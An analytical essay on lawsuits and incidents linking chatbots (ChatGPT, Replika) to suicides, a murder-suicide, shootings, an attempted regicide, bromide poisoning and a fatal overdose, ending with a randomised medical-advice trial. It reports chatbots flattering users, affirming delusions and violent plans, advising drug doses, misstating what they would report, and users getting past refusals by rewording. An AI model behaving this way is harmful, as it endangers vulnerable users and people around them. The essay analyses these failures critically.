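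The argument from the terms of use is the weakest of the three, at least outside a courtroom. A clause in the terms is only an instruction, in this case to a child, and under IMDA's framework, an instruction alone isn't enough even for an AI agent. It's also hard to call the use unforeseeable, because the company had written rules for how ChatGPT should answer suicidal users. Raine did get past at least one refusal by giving a harmless reason for his question, but according to the complaint, ChatGPT had already suggested that reason to him.

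### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI gave part of the explanation in a post called *Helping people when they need it most*, published the day the Raines sued and mentioned in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges than in long ones, where parts of the model's safety training can degrade. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

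Both sides can be partly right if the safeguards worked at some points, producing the 100 directions to seek help, and failed at others, allowing the replies in the complaint. OpenAI was describing a general weakness, however, and nobody has published an analysis showing that it made ChatGPT's replies to Raine worse.

A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so hundreds of intimate messages may pull the next reply away from what the model learned in training. Heavy use would also raise the risk even if the model never degraded. If one reply in a thousand were dangerous, independently of the others, a user who got ten replies a day would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a dangerous one that day. For a user who got 300 replies a day, the chance would be about 26 per cent in a day and 88 per cent in a week. Raine was a very heavy user, so he was likely to see a rare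 failure sooner than most users.

Tests of single replies would miss both effects, just as they would probably have missed the danger in Setzer's last chat. A company would also need new evidence from long conversations for each new model. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said that GPT-5, released that August, had made significant progress in reducing sycophancy and avoiding emotional reliance. This is the right kind of claim, because it is about behaviour, but it comes from the company that sells the model.

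### The coordinated California cases

No court has decided whether ChatGPT contributed to Raine's death. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the suit by Raine's parents with eleven others as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported coordination. Matthew Raine opposed it, as did the bank that represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT. Murphy stayed all twelve cases until a coordination trial judge took over, which prevented any challenge to the complaints in the meantime. Public reports up to early December 2026 show no ruling on the merits since then and no trial date.

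The legal questions resemble those in *Garcia*. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, which matters because strict product liability applies to products. The California court will probably also have to consider whether the output is protected speech. Judge Conway's decision on these points doesn't bind that court because she is a federal judge in Florida.

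Four of the coordinated cases add a claim that Garcia's lawyers didn't have. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that they allege a violation of California's statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. A person can commit that offence by words alone, so in this area of law at least, the legislature has already decided that text can be an act. It is less clear whether a company can "deliberately" encourage someone through a model's output, and proving it will be difficult.

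The later complaints, which remain allegations, cover much more than suicide. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's death (Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*), and Florida sued over similar safety concerns. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted thirteen new complaints on 13 and 14 October alone. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, and one was a proposed class action over children's data. The other four came from individuals or their families. Two of those plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say months of conversation drove them into psychosis, according to their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026). James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, though prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against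 her for lack of evidence. In another suit that month, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o wrote her a 25-day schedule for coming off her medication (International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*).

### A system that can't raise the alarm

The Raines' lawyers complain that ChatGPT never started "any emergency protocol", but it had none to start. A teacher who read the same messages would have phoned Raine's parents, whereas the model could write only to Raine. The homework company offers this same restriction as proof of safety.

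So taking powers away from a system can also take away a remedy. The three-step argument misses this because it covers only losses that could come from using a permission, and a missing permission can't be used. In STPA, a hazard analysis method, one of the standard ways for a system to become unsafe is that nobody provides a control action when it's needed. Here the hazard is that a suicidal user tells the system what he plans and nobody who could help him finds out. A model with no permissions can do nothing about this itself.

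OpenAI, unlike its model, could have had staff read the flagged messages and could have built a way to reach a parent. In September 2025, after Raine's death, it introduced parental controls that let a parent and a teenager link their accounts. The parent can turn off memory or image generation and set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. If OpenAI's systems detect signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small team of people reviews the case and can alert the parent by email, text message or phone notification, but the parent can't read the conversation.

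Under Meta's Rule of Two, this change makes the product riskier, because a system that reads whatever a user types and holds private information about him can now also trigger a message to someone else. The rule calls for human supervision in such cases, and OpenAI's reviewers provide it. A false alarm could teach a teenager to hide his feelings, and an alert could go to a parent who is the cause of the trouble. These risks are reasons to design the alert carefully, and they have to be weighed against Raine's death, which happened when there was no alert.

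It is hard to say how well the alerts work. They can help only if the family has linked the accounts, the classifier detects the danger, and a reviewer acts in time. Raine's 377 flagged messages suggest that the classifier would have had many chances to detect it. But the zero score on his last photograph suggests that it can miss danger when detection is most important. Most of the public evidence comes from plaintiffs. Florida's attorney general begins the state's *Complaint* (2026) with the words "Not so" and a reference to OpenAI's page on parental controls. Bernard and Hendrix report that the other states say some of the company's guardrails are easy to get around.

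### The Habib complaint

The most troubling allegation about OpenAI's alerts is that the company never warned the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide on 22 April 2026, about seven months after the alerts were introduced. His parents were among those who sued in October. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives their account. For nearly three years he had used ChatGPT occasionally, for homework, cameras and hiking routes. In January 2026 he asked it about Stoicism. They say that over three months it led him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about death, although his age was available to it. At about 2.10 a.m. on 30 March, 23 days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life. His mother said that she was asleep in the same house and that ChatGPT "didn't wake anyone up".

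If the family's accounts were linked, either the classifier or the reviewers failed. If they weren't, the system had no linked parent account to alert, and a safeguard that parents must set up doesn't protect children whose parents have never heard of it.

The case also weakens two of OpenAI's possible answers. Habib's family say he had no history of mental illness, so the company may not be able to point to earlier risk factors as it did with Raine, though a teenager can hide such a history. It also can't easily blame an old model, as it did when Wan's parents sued and it replied that she had used a model it had since discontinued. International Business Times UK reports that GPT-4o was removed from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, and Habib asked his question more than six weeks later, on 30 March.

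LBCI reports the family's allegation that on the night he died, ChatGPT "helped him schedule" an Instagram post for publication after his death. Tech Justice Law's announcement of the suit doesn't mention the post. The allegation might suggest that a tool played a part, but the published accounts don't make clear whether ChatGPT explained how to use Instagram's own scheduling function or operated it through some connection to his account. If it only explained the function, its involvement was limited to text throughout. If it scheduled the post itself, it made a tool call that night, which tighter permissions could have prevented. Those permissions would have stopped only the post, however, and the harm that the family describes came from the three months of conversation before his death.

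## Violence against others: the Windsor Castle intruder and the killing of Suzanne Adams

In December 2021 a man who had been talking to a character on Replika, a companion chatbot, went to Windsor Castle to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In August 2025 a man who had been talking to ChatGPT killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams of Connecticut. Setzer and Raine had at least chosen the product and read its replies, but neither the Queen nor Adams ever used the chatbot involved. When a user attacks someone else, the victim never sees the text and has no chance to disbelieve it.

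### Chail's messages to Sarai

Shortly after 8.10 a.m. on 25 December, a police officer saw Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, walking through the castle's private grounds in a metal mask. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He was holding a loaded crossbow with the safety catch off. He later pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign (an offence under the Treason Act 1842), having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill.

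The fullest account of the Windsor Castle case is *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023). The judge heard psychiatric evidence over six days and had to decide which of it to accept, so his account deserves more trust than the untested legal complaints in the Setzer and Raine cases.

Chail had joined Replika on 2 December. The app lets users create an artificial companion and see it on screen while chatting with it. He named his companion Sarai, and RNZ (2023) reported that he exchanged more than 5,000 messages with it. Nothing in Hilliard's account suggests that Sarai could act outside the conversation. Chail himself bought the crossbow and an escape ladder online and booked the train to Windsor.

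Several of Sarai's replies encouraged Chail. He asked whether Sarai still loved him now that it knew he was an assassin, and it replied "Absolutely I do", according to RNZ. On 13 December he asked if he was mad, and Sarai said it didn't think so. On 17 December he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and Sarai replied, "That's very wise", Fortune (2023) reported. Five days later he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai said that would be all right.

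Other replies discouraged him. On 11 December he said that he would probably die, and Sarai answered that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve he said that he would die the next day. Sarai told him it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death. It is hard to find a consistent attitude to the plan in these replies. The program seems to have given an affectionate answer to whatever he had just typed, which is roughly what people want from a companion app.

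### What the judge found

The dates make it very unlikely that Replika gave Chail the idea. He told a psychiatrist that a visit to Amritsar in 2018 had made him angry about the 1919 massacre there, and that he came up with the plan in early 2021 to give his life a purpose. That spring he applied for jobs with the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards, partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he installed the app.

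Two psychiatrists who had treated Chail at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought that he had been psychotic, meaning that he had lost contact with reality. Nigel Blackwood, a psychiatrist instructed by the prosecution, disagreed. He noted that Chail had wondered in the chat whether Sarai loved him only because of its programming, and concluded that Chail could still tell that he was talking to an AI.

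The two sides differed less about the chatbot. Dr Brown, one of the Broadmoor psychiatrists, thought that a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement it appeared to give. Blackwood thought that the chatbot's supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions. Both were cautious, but their agreement is good evidence because it doesn't depend on which diagnosis was right.

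Hilliard accepted that Chail was psychotic by 25 December and may have been since September. He said Chail was deluded in believing that he was communicating with an angel through the Replika chatbot, and gave weight to Chail's expectation of meeting Sarai after death. He also found that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill and still bore significant responsibility. Hilliard made no finding that the chatbot caused the offences, and did not need one to assess Chail's culpability.

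Hilliard did, however, accept that the chatbot's words had affected what Chail did at the end. Chail told the police that in the castle grounds he had remembered the chatbot telling him that his purpose was to live, and so had given himself up. The evidence for his reasons is mainly his own word, and an armed officer had found him by then. But the messages contain the reply he remembered, and Hilliard treated it as the reason he abandoned the plan. Although the text helped to stop an attack, the judge's conclusion that it changed a man's physical actions counts against the homework company's unstated assumption just as much as a harmful reply would.

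Hilliard sentenced Chail in October 2023 to nine years in custody and a further five years on licence (supervised release). Chail was to stay at Broadmoor until he had received the treatment he needed, then serve any remaining time in prison.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg's conversations with ChatGPT

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, lived with his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut. Police said that he beat and strangled her and then killed himself (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, 2025). The lawsuits date the deaths to 5 August 2025, after he had spent hundreds of hours with GPT-4o over several months (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

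Some of the evidence comes from several hours of video that Soelberg posted, in which he scrolls through his chats. Collins and colleagues report that in the chats shown, ChatGPT assures him that he isn't mentally ill, supports his belief in a conspiracy against him and tells him that he was picked out for a divine purpose. He made the videos before any lawsuit, so they are better evidence than a lawyer's paraphrase, although he chose what to film.

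For example, according to the Adams estate's complaint, which The Independent quotes, Soelberg told ChatGPT that a printer in his mother's home office blinked when he walked by, and ChatGPT replied that it was a surveillance device and that his mother was either knowingly protecting it or acting under "internal programming or conditioning". When she was annoyed that he had switched it off, ChatGPT allegedly called her reaction "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset", a line the Florida Attorney General quotes in the state's complaint. Most people would be annoyed if someone switched off their printer, but ChatGPT treated her annoyance as evidence against her, and it could have interpreted almost anything she did next the same way.

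Soelberg's estate makes the stronger allegation that ChatGPT first confirmed his suspicions and before long was "independently suggesting delusions". *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, published by the estate's lawyers, Hagens Berman, quotes this claim. Selected excerpts can't show who raised an idea first, so checking it would require the full logs, which the Adams estate says OpenAI has declined to provide. The public chats contain no specific conversation about Soelberg killing himself or his mother.

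Soelberg's troubles began before ChatGPT existed. His estate's own complaint describes a divorce in 2018 and alcohol abuse, according to Legal Newsline. In it, the estate also blames ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations for deepening his psychosis. As in Raine's case, memory did not let ChatGPT reach anyone but its user, so it could affect Soelberg's mother only through him.

### Two estates and one ruling

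First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in a California state court on 11 December 2025. Collins and colleagues describe it as the first wrongful death suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide. The San Francisco Superior Court later coordinated the suit with the Raines'. On 29 December Emily Lyons, who administers the estate of Adams's killer, Soelberg, filed a separate suit against OpenAI in federal court.

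OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case under the Colorado River doctrine, which allows a federal court to step aside, in exceptional circumstances, when a similar case is already before a state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, so both cases can proceed. He reasoned that the state case might not settle the federal one, because GPT-4o could have caused Adams's death by encouraging violence against others without causing Soelberg's suicide, or the reverse. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him explaining that OpenAI might also have known about one of these risks and not the other.

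In the ruling, Seeborg decided only that one court needn't wait for another. He didn't consider whether the conversations caused either death, whether OpenAI owed Adams a duty, or whether ChatGPT's output is protected speech. He also didn't decide whether Lyons's allegations would support a claim if they were true, which Judge Conway did decide for most of Garcia's claims.

His distinction between the two risks is still useful outside court. A safety case that lists "a user is harmed" as a loss doesn't cover Adams's death. Most of the safeguards that companies added after the teenagers' deaths, such as crisis lines, age checks and alerts to parents, are also meant to protect the user. Adams could have benefited only if ChatGPT had disagreed with her son, or if somebody had intervened or warned her.

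### How approval can train a model to agree

Replika's replies to Chail and ChatGPT's replies to Soelberg were both mostly agreeable. A chatbot can become sycophantic without anyone intending it. Once a language model can produce fluent text, its developers usually train it further on people's reactions. People choose the better of two replies or press a thumbs-up button, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what people approved of. If people tend to prefer a reply that agrees with them to a correct one that doesn't, this training rewards agreement, even when the user is wrong. For example, a man who thinks his printer is watching him will probably approve of a reply that confirms his belief.

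A long conversation may make the problem worse, as it may have done for Raine. Once the user and the chatbot treat the printer as a surveillance device, they can easily move on to asking who operates it.

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 within days because it was "overly flattering or agreeable", as quoted in techyes' *Tumbler ridge chagpt openai lawsuit* (2026). The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This is an important admission about how training on approval can go wrong, but the update explains little about these two cases. Chail used another company's product more than three years earlier, and Soelberg killed his mother more than three months after the withdrawal. The two estates have to show that GPT-4o was dangerously sycophantic without that update.

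In its complaint, Florida alleges that OpenAI designed its chatbot to be sycophantic to draw users into longer conversations. If OpenAI had wanted flattery above all else, it probably would not have withdrawn the update so quickly. But it does face commercial pressure to please users who like being agreed with. Collins and colleagues report that after OpenAI tried to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, some users complained that it had curtailed the chatbot's personality too much, and Altman promised to bring some of it back.

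Florida's complaint relays several measurements of how often chatbots agree:

- The *Washington Post* analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations and reported in November 2025 that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Most questions may simply deserve a yes, so this is weak evidence of flattery.
- Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs of Allan Brooks, a man whom ChatGPT had convinced that he had made a great mathematical discovery. He found agreement in 86 per cent of its messages and flattery in 91 per cent. That is a striking result, but Adler chose the logs because the conversation had gone badly.
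- Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist, posed as a distressed teenager to several chatbots in a study published in August 2025. They supported staying alone in a bedroom for a month 90 per cent of the time, and dropping out of school 40 per cent of the time. The chatbots evidently didn't agree with everything, but a month of isolation is a bad plan for a depressed teenager.

None of these figures compares an older model with a newer one on the same questions, so they can't show whether the changes in GPT-5 worked. More recently, in May 2026, about three months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app, a *Mother Jones* reporter described posing as someone planning a mass shooting. He asked about rifles with reference to school shootings, and ChatGPT recommended one that "could be a great choice for your needs". One reporter's test doesn't give a failure rate, but it shows that even after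 GPT-4o was retired, ChatGPT could still recommend a weapon to a user who referred to school shootings.

### Radicalisation, delusion and planning

The videos are good evidence that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's delusions by confirming his false beliefs about particular people. The Adams estate claims that ChatGPT radicalised him against his mother, but radicalisation means adopting an ideology that justifies violence, and nothing in the published chats suggests that he had one. The videos also contain no sign that ChatGPT helped him plan an attack by giving him information or advice that would make it easier to carry out.

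Chail did have an ideology, which combined a desire for revenge for Amritsar and for racial injustice with ideas from *Star Wars* about destroying old empires. But he held it before he had the app, so Replika can't have radicalised him, though it may have strengthened his resolve. There is better evidence that it reinforced a delusion, since he expected to join Sarai after death and Sarai agreed. There is also a little evidence that it helped him plan. Sarai approved of his going early, and he wrote in his journal that Sarai had told him his target would be at a castle, which may have been a guess. Neither man's case clearly shows a chatbot turning someone into an extremist.

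Reinforcing delusions and helping with planning call for different safeguards. Filtering out extremist propaganda and refusing every question about weapons would not have changed any of Soelberg's public chats. To avoid reinforcing his delusions, ChatGPT would have had to disagree with him, perhaps hundreds of times, while he pressed it to agree. Refusal works much better against planning, provided that the model or a filter can detect a plan.

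### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba at Florida State University and injured six other people. State prosecutors reviewed the ChatGPT logs of the accused, a student, Phoenix Ikner, and then opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* that if ChatGPT were a person "it would be facing charges for murder".

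The state's civil complaint of June 2026 quotes from the conversations, relying largely on a lawsuit by a victim's widow. Ikner allegedly asked how many deaths would bring a school shooting national attention, and ChatGPT replied that fewer deaths could be enough at an elementary school or a major college. He also asked when the student union was busiest and, less than a day before the attack, what would happen if there were a mass shooting at the university. Minutes before the shooting, ChatGPT allegedly explained how to operate the pistol. These extracts support the claim that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack. The two also discussed Hitler and political violence, according to the complaint, but the quoted replies don't show ChatGPT changing his views.

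Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026) reports that OpenAI says ChatGPT merely provided factual information and isn't responsible. This defence is reasonable for each question taken alone. New students want to know when the union is busy, gun owners want to know how their guns work, and a criminologist might well ask about press coverage. The defence is much weaker when one user asks all of these questions, a pattern that a filter for single messages would miss.

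A tool may have played a small part. ChatGPT might have used a web search to answer the question about the student union, though the published extracts don't show whether it did. If it did, tighter permissions might have prevented that answer, but a student at the university could also have got the information by walking past the building.

Uthmeier has asked how OpenAI could see someone planning a murder over days or weeks and "not alert authorities" (WFSU, 2026). The extracts show what ChatGPT wrote, but not that anyone at the company had read it before the attack.

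### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

In another case, on 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people at her family's home and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI's automated abuse detection had flagged her account eight months earlier, and about a dozen employees had reviewed her conversations, according to The Next Web (2026). They debated telling the police but decided against it. The company banned the account but concluded that her activity didn't meet its criteria for an imminent threat, according to Fortune (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

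The Tumbler Ridge case is the best evidence so far of what a chatbot company knew before an attack, and strong evidence of how it responded, because much of the information comes from OpenAI. In a letter dated 23 April, Altman told the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". The public knows much less about what ChatGPT wrote to the attacker. diyhaven858's *OpenAI CEO apologizes to Tumbler Ridge community* reports that she had described scenarios involving gun violence. This doesn't show whether the replies encouraged or helped her, so the case is weak evidence about the chatbot's influence.

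The ban restricted access, as Character.AI's exclusion of minors did, but Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI said that she must have evaded its safeguards. According to techyes, the victims' families allege that she followed the company's instructions for opening a new account after a ban.

With hindsight the staff's decision looks terrible, but it is hard to write a general rule for when to refer users to police. Many people write violent fiction, and a visit from armed police can be dangerous. If one in a million of OpenAI's 700 million weekly users wrote something equally alarming in a given week, its staff would have 700 cases to judge, nearly all of them harmless. OpenAI has since adopted more flexible criteria for referring accounts and set up direct contacts with Canadian police, diyhaven858 reports. With more flexible criteria, OpenAI will catch more real threats but also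 send police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone, and it would have to measure both effects.

Users may also get a false idea of what the company will do. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told Joshua Enneking, who died by suicide in 2025, that it would report his suicidal thoughts to the authorities if he gave specific, imminent plans, and that no report followed. If this is true, ChatGPT misled Enneking by claiming an ability it didn't have or didn't use, even though a list of its actual permissions would have been correct.

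American law already recognises a duty to protect third parties in one similar relationship. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which can mean warning them. OpenAI will presumably reply that it isn't a therapist. The facts also match the ruling only in part. Soelberg's chats identified his mother, but those made public never mention killing her. OpenAI's staff were alarmed by Van Rootselaar's chats, though the published accounts don't say she named a victim.

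A closer match is a California lawsuit by a woman known as Jane Doe, described in eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*. Doe alleges that her former partner stalked and harassed her after months of conversations with ChatGPT that deepened his paranoid and grandiose beliefs. She also alleges that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings that he was dangerous. If she can prove that, OpenAI can't say that no victim was identifiable or that the danger was hidden among millions of chats.

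## Medical and drug advice: a poisoning, an overdose and a randomised trial

Setzer, Raine, Chail and Soelberg were all unhappy or deluded when they talked to a chatbot, and their conversations lasted weeks or months. A person can also come to harm by calmly asking a practical question and acting on the answer.

### A substitute for table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department and said his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no history of physical or mental illness. He was very thirsty but didn't trust the water staff offered him. Within a day he was seeing and hearing things that weren't there. When he tried to escape, the doctors held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic drug.

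The first clue was a blood test in which his chloride seemed far too high, which didn't fit the rest of his blood chemistry. The usual chloride test also picks up bromide, which is chemically similar, and with advice from poison-control specialists the doctors concluded that he probably had bromism, or bromide poisoning. A more specific test later measured his bromide at 1,700 milligrams per litre, and the top of the normal range is 7.3. He had also noticed acne, tiredness, poor sleep and slight unsteadiness, all signs of bromism. The doctors gave him intravenous fluids, and he recovered over a three-week stay. Two weeks after he went home, he was still well without the antipsychotic.

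Once he had improved, he explained that he had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him, but could find advice only on cutting down the sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, so he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out the chloride. After reading in a reply from ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. The doctors think the reply was probably about other uses, such as cleaning.

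The doctors didn't have the patient's chat log, so they never saw that reply. From the dates, they could tell only that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide. It said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. Their test shows that ChatGPT could give such an answer, but it doesn't establish what the patient was told. Some retellings left out this uncertainty. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states as fact that the chatbot suggested the swap, and Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) says a newspaper headline sensationalised a less dramatic article.

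If he asked only about chemistry, the answer may have been correct, because bromide does replace chloride in some uses. A chemist checking the reply for errors could have approved it. The answer became dangerous only because he meant to eat the substitute, and he may never have told the chatbot that. The doctors think it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to a patient who wanted a salt substitute, but the expert would have known that the question came from a patient.

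Nothing in the case report suggests that ChatGPT did anything except reply. The man found the seller and placed the order himself, so this looks like a case of harm through text alone. The weakness in the evidence is that nobody can say what ChatGPT wrote, although a laboratory measured the poison. In Adam Raine's case, the messages survive but the parties dispute their effect.

Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI referred a reporter to its terms, under which its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. But the man wasn't ill when he asked and didn't want a diagnosis or treatment, so he could have read the clause carefully and still thought his question was allowed.

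### Sam Nelson's questions about drugs

Sam Nelson, a psychology student at the University of California, Merced, died on 31 May 2025, aged 19. He had taken alcohol, Xanax (a prescription drug for anxiety) and kratom (a herbal product with opioid-like effects), which together probably stopped his breathing. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, found a ChatGPT conversation from that night on his computer. She gave 18 months of his chat logs to the news site SFGATE, whose article *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) is the fullest account of them. A reporter's reading of the logs is better evidence than a complaint written to win a case, although both rely on selected extracts.

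In the first exchange in the logs, in November 2023, Nelson asked ChatGPT how much kratom would give him a strong high and said he wanted to avoid an overdose. ChatGPT refused to give any guidance and told him to see a health professional. He typed "Hopefully I don't overdose then" and closed the tab.

By early 2025 he could get past a refusal by rewording his question. In February he asked whether it was safe to combine a "high dose" of Xanax with cannabis, and ChatGPT said firmly that it was not. He changed this to a "moderate amount", and after a short exchange ChatGPT told him how to combine them. In other conversations it planned his use of cough syrup as a hallucinogen and suggested music to go with it. When he said that he might take more next time, it told him, "You're doing this right."

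Two weeks before Nelson died, ChatGPT's advice to him went from good to bad in a single day. On 17 May someone using his account, apparently a friend, wrote that Nelson had taken a huge overdose of Xanax. ChatGPT called it a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help. Over the next ten hours more questions came from the account. ChatGPT kept giving warnings, but it also explained how to get a stronger effect from the drug and said that Xanax could ease the nausea caused by kratom. Later Nelson, who seemed to have taken both, asked whether they could blur his vision and said he didn't want to hear about the dangers. ChatGPT mentioned that the drugs might be depressing his nervous system, but told him that what he felt was normal and probably temporary. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he couldn't have answered that question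 without discussing the dangers.

At 12.21 a.m. on 31 May, Nelson asked whether Xanax would relieve his nausea from kratom. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and that he should take Xanax only if he hadn't taken other depressants such as alcohol. It then suggested a dose and offered more help if he still felt sick in an hour. Nelson had been drinking, so SFGATE's conclusion that he did not follow the advice is literally true. Smolin said that he would never recommend any dose of Xanax to someone using kratom.

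His safety depended on whether he had drunk alcohol, and ChatGPT left him to check that himself, after midnight and with a drug already in his body. A pharmacist would have asked whether he had been drinking, but the published extracts don't show ChatGPT asking. Smolin sees the lack of follow-up questions as a general failing of AI advice.

His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 12 May 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death* reports their claim that ChatGPT prescribed the combination without any warning of risk. That claim is hard to reconcile with the warning SFGATE describes. The lawyers' announcement, Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, quotes one of the lawyers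 making a narrower complaint, that ChatGPT never warned that the mix could be fatal. The announcement also alleges that ChatGPT failed to recognise physical signs that the son was dying, so the lawyers may be relying on messages that SFGATE didn't quote.

OpenAI replied that Nelson had used a version of ChatGPT that it has since updated and withdrawn from the public, according to CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*. The company added that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care and that its current safeguards are designed to handle harmful requests safely. Withdrawing a model removes the danger from that model, but OpenAI needs evidence of how the successor behaves to show that it is safer.

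### One bad answer and a gradual change

Developers should find it fairly easy to catch the kind of answer the salt experimenter apparently got, because they can ask ChatGPT what replaces chloride, read the reply and correct it. The same test would not have caught what happened to Nelson. A tester who sent Nelson's first message, from November 2023, would have received a refusal, and one who sent his first message of 17 May would have received excellent emergency advice.

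It is tempting to say that ChatGPT gradually learned to please him, but the logs fit several explanations:

- The model changed. Nelson's lawyers blame GPT-4o, but an earlier model must have written the refusal of November 2023.
- OpenAI may have changed the rules. Turner-Scott told CBS News that the company had removed programming that made the chatbot stop a conversation, which resembles an allegation in the Raine case.
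- ChatGPT drew on his history. SFGATE reports that his stored history was completely full by the time he died, so earlier conversations heavily influenced new replies.
- Nelson learned how to ask. He sometimes presented a question as theoretical, and sometimes ordered ChatGPT not to dodge it.

All four may have contributed, as may the weakening of safeguards in long conversations, which OpenAI has admitted. Sending his last question from a new account with no history would have helped separate these possible causes, but OpenAI has since removed GPT-4o from the consumer app. Only the stored history resembles a tool, and, as in Raine's case, it affected only the replies.

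This doesn't show that ChatGPT should have kept refusing. Nelson wrote in his first message that there wasn't much information online, and the refusal left him with the same plan and no more knowledge. Harm reduction workers, who try to make drug use less dangerous without insisting that people stop, would say he needed an accurate answer. ChatGPT used their vocabulary, praising his "good harm reduction instincts" while encouraging him to take more. An accurate answer on his last night would have been that no amount of Xanax was safe for him.

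### The Oxford trial

Two cases can't show how often medical advice from a chatbot goes wrong, or whether the same people would have done better without it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial of 1,298 adults in the UK. The researchers, most of them at Oxford, registered their plan in advance and collected the data between August and October 2024. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

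Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about a person at home who has to decide whether to seek medical care. In one, a student gets a sudden and very severe headache at the cinema. The underlying conditions ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung, and each scenario included irrelevant details, as real life does. Participants worked through two scenarios each, choosing a level of care from five options, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and naming every medical condition they thought relevant.

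The three doctors had all agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, drew up the list of relevant conditions. The marking was generous, since a participant succeeded by naming one condition from the list, even if their other guesses were wrong.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to four groups. In three of them, people talked to GPT-4o (340 participants), Llama 3 (343) or Command R+ (314), without knowing which one. The 301 people in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most chose a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group produced 600 answers.

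The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models with no participant involved. The table compares those results with what appeared in the models' replies to participants.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
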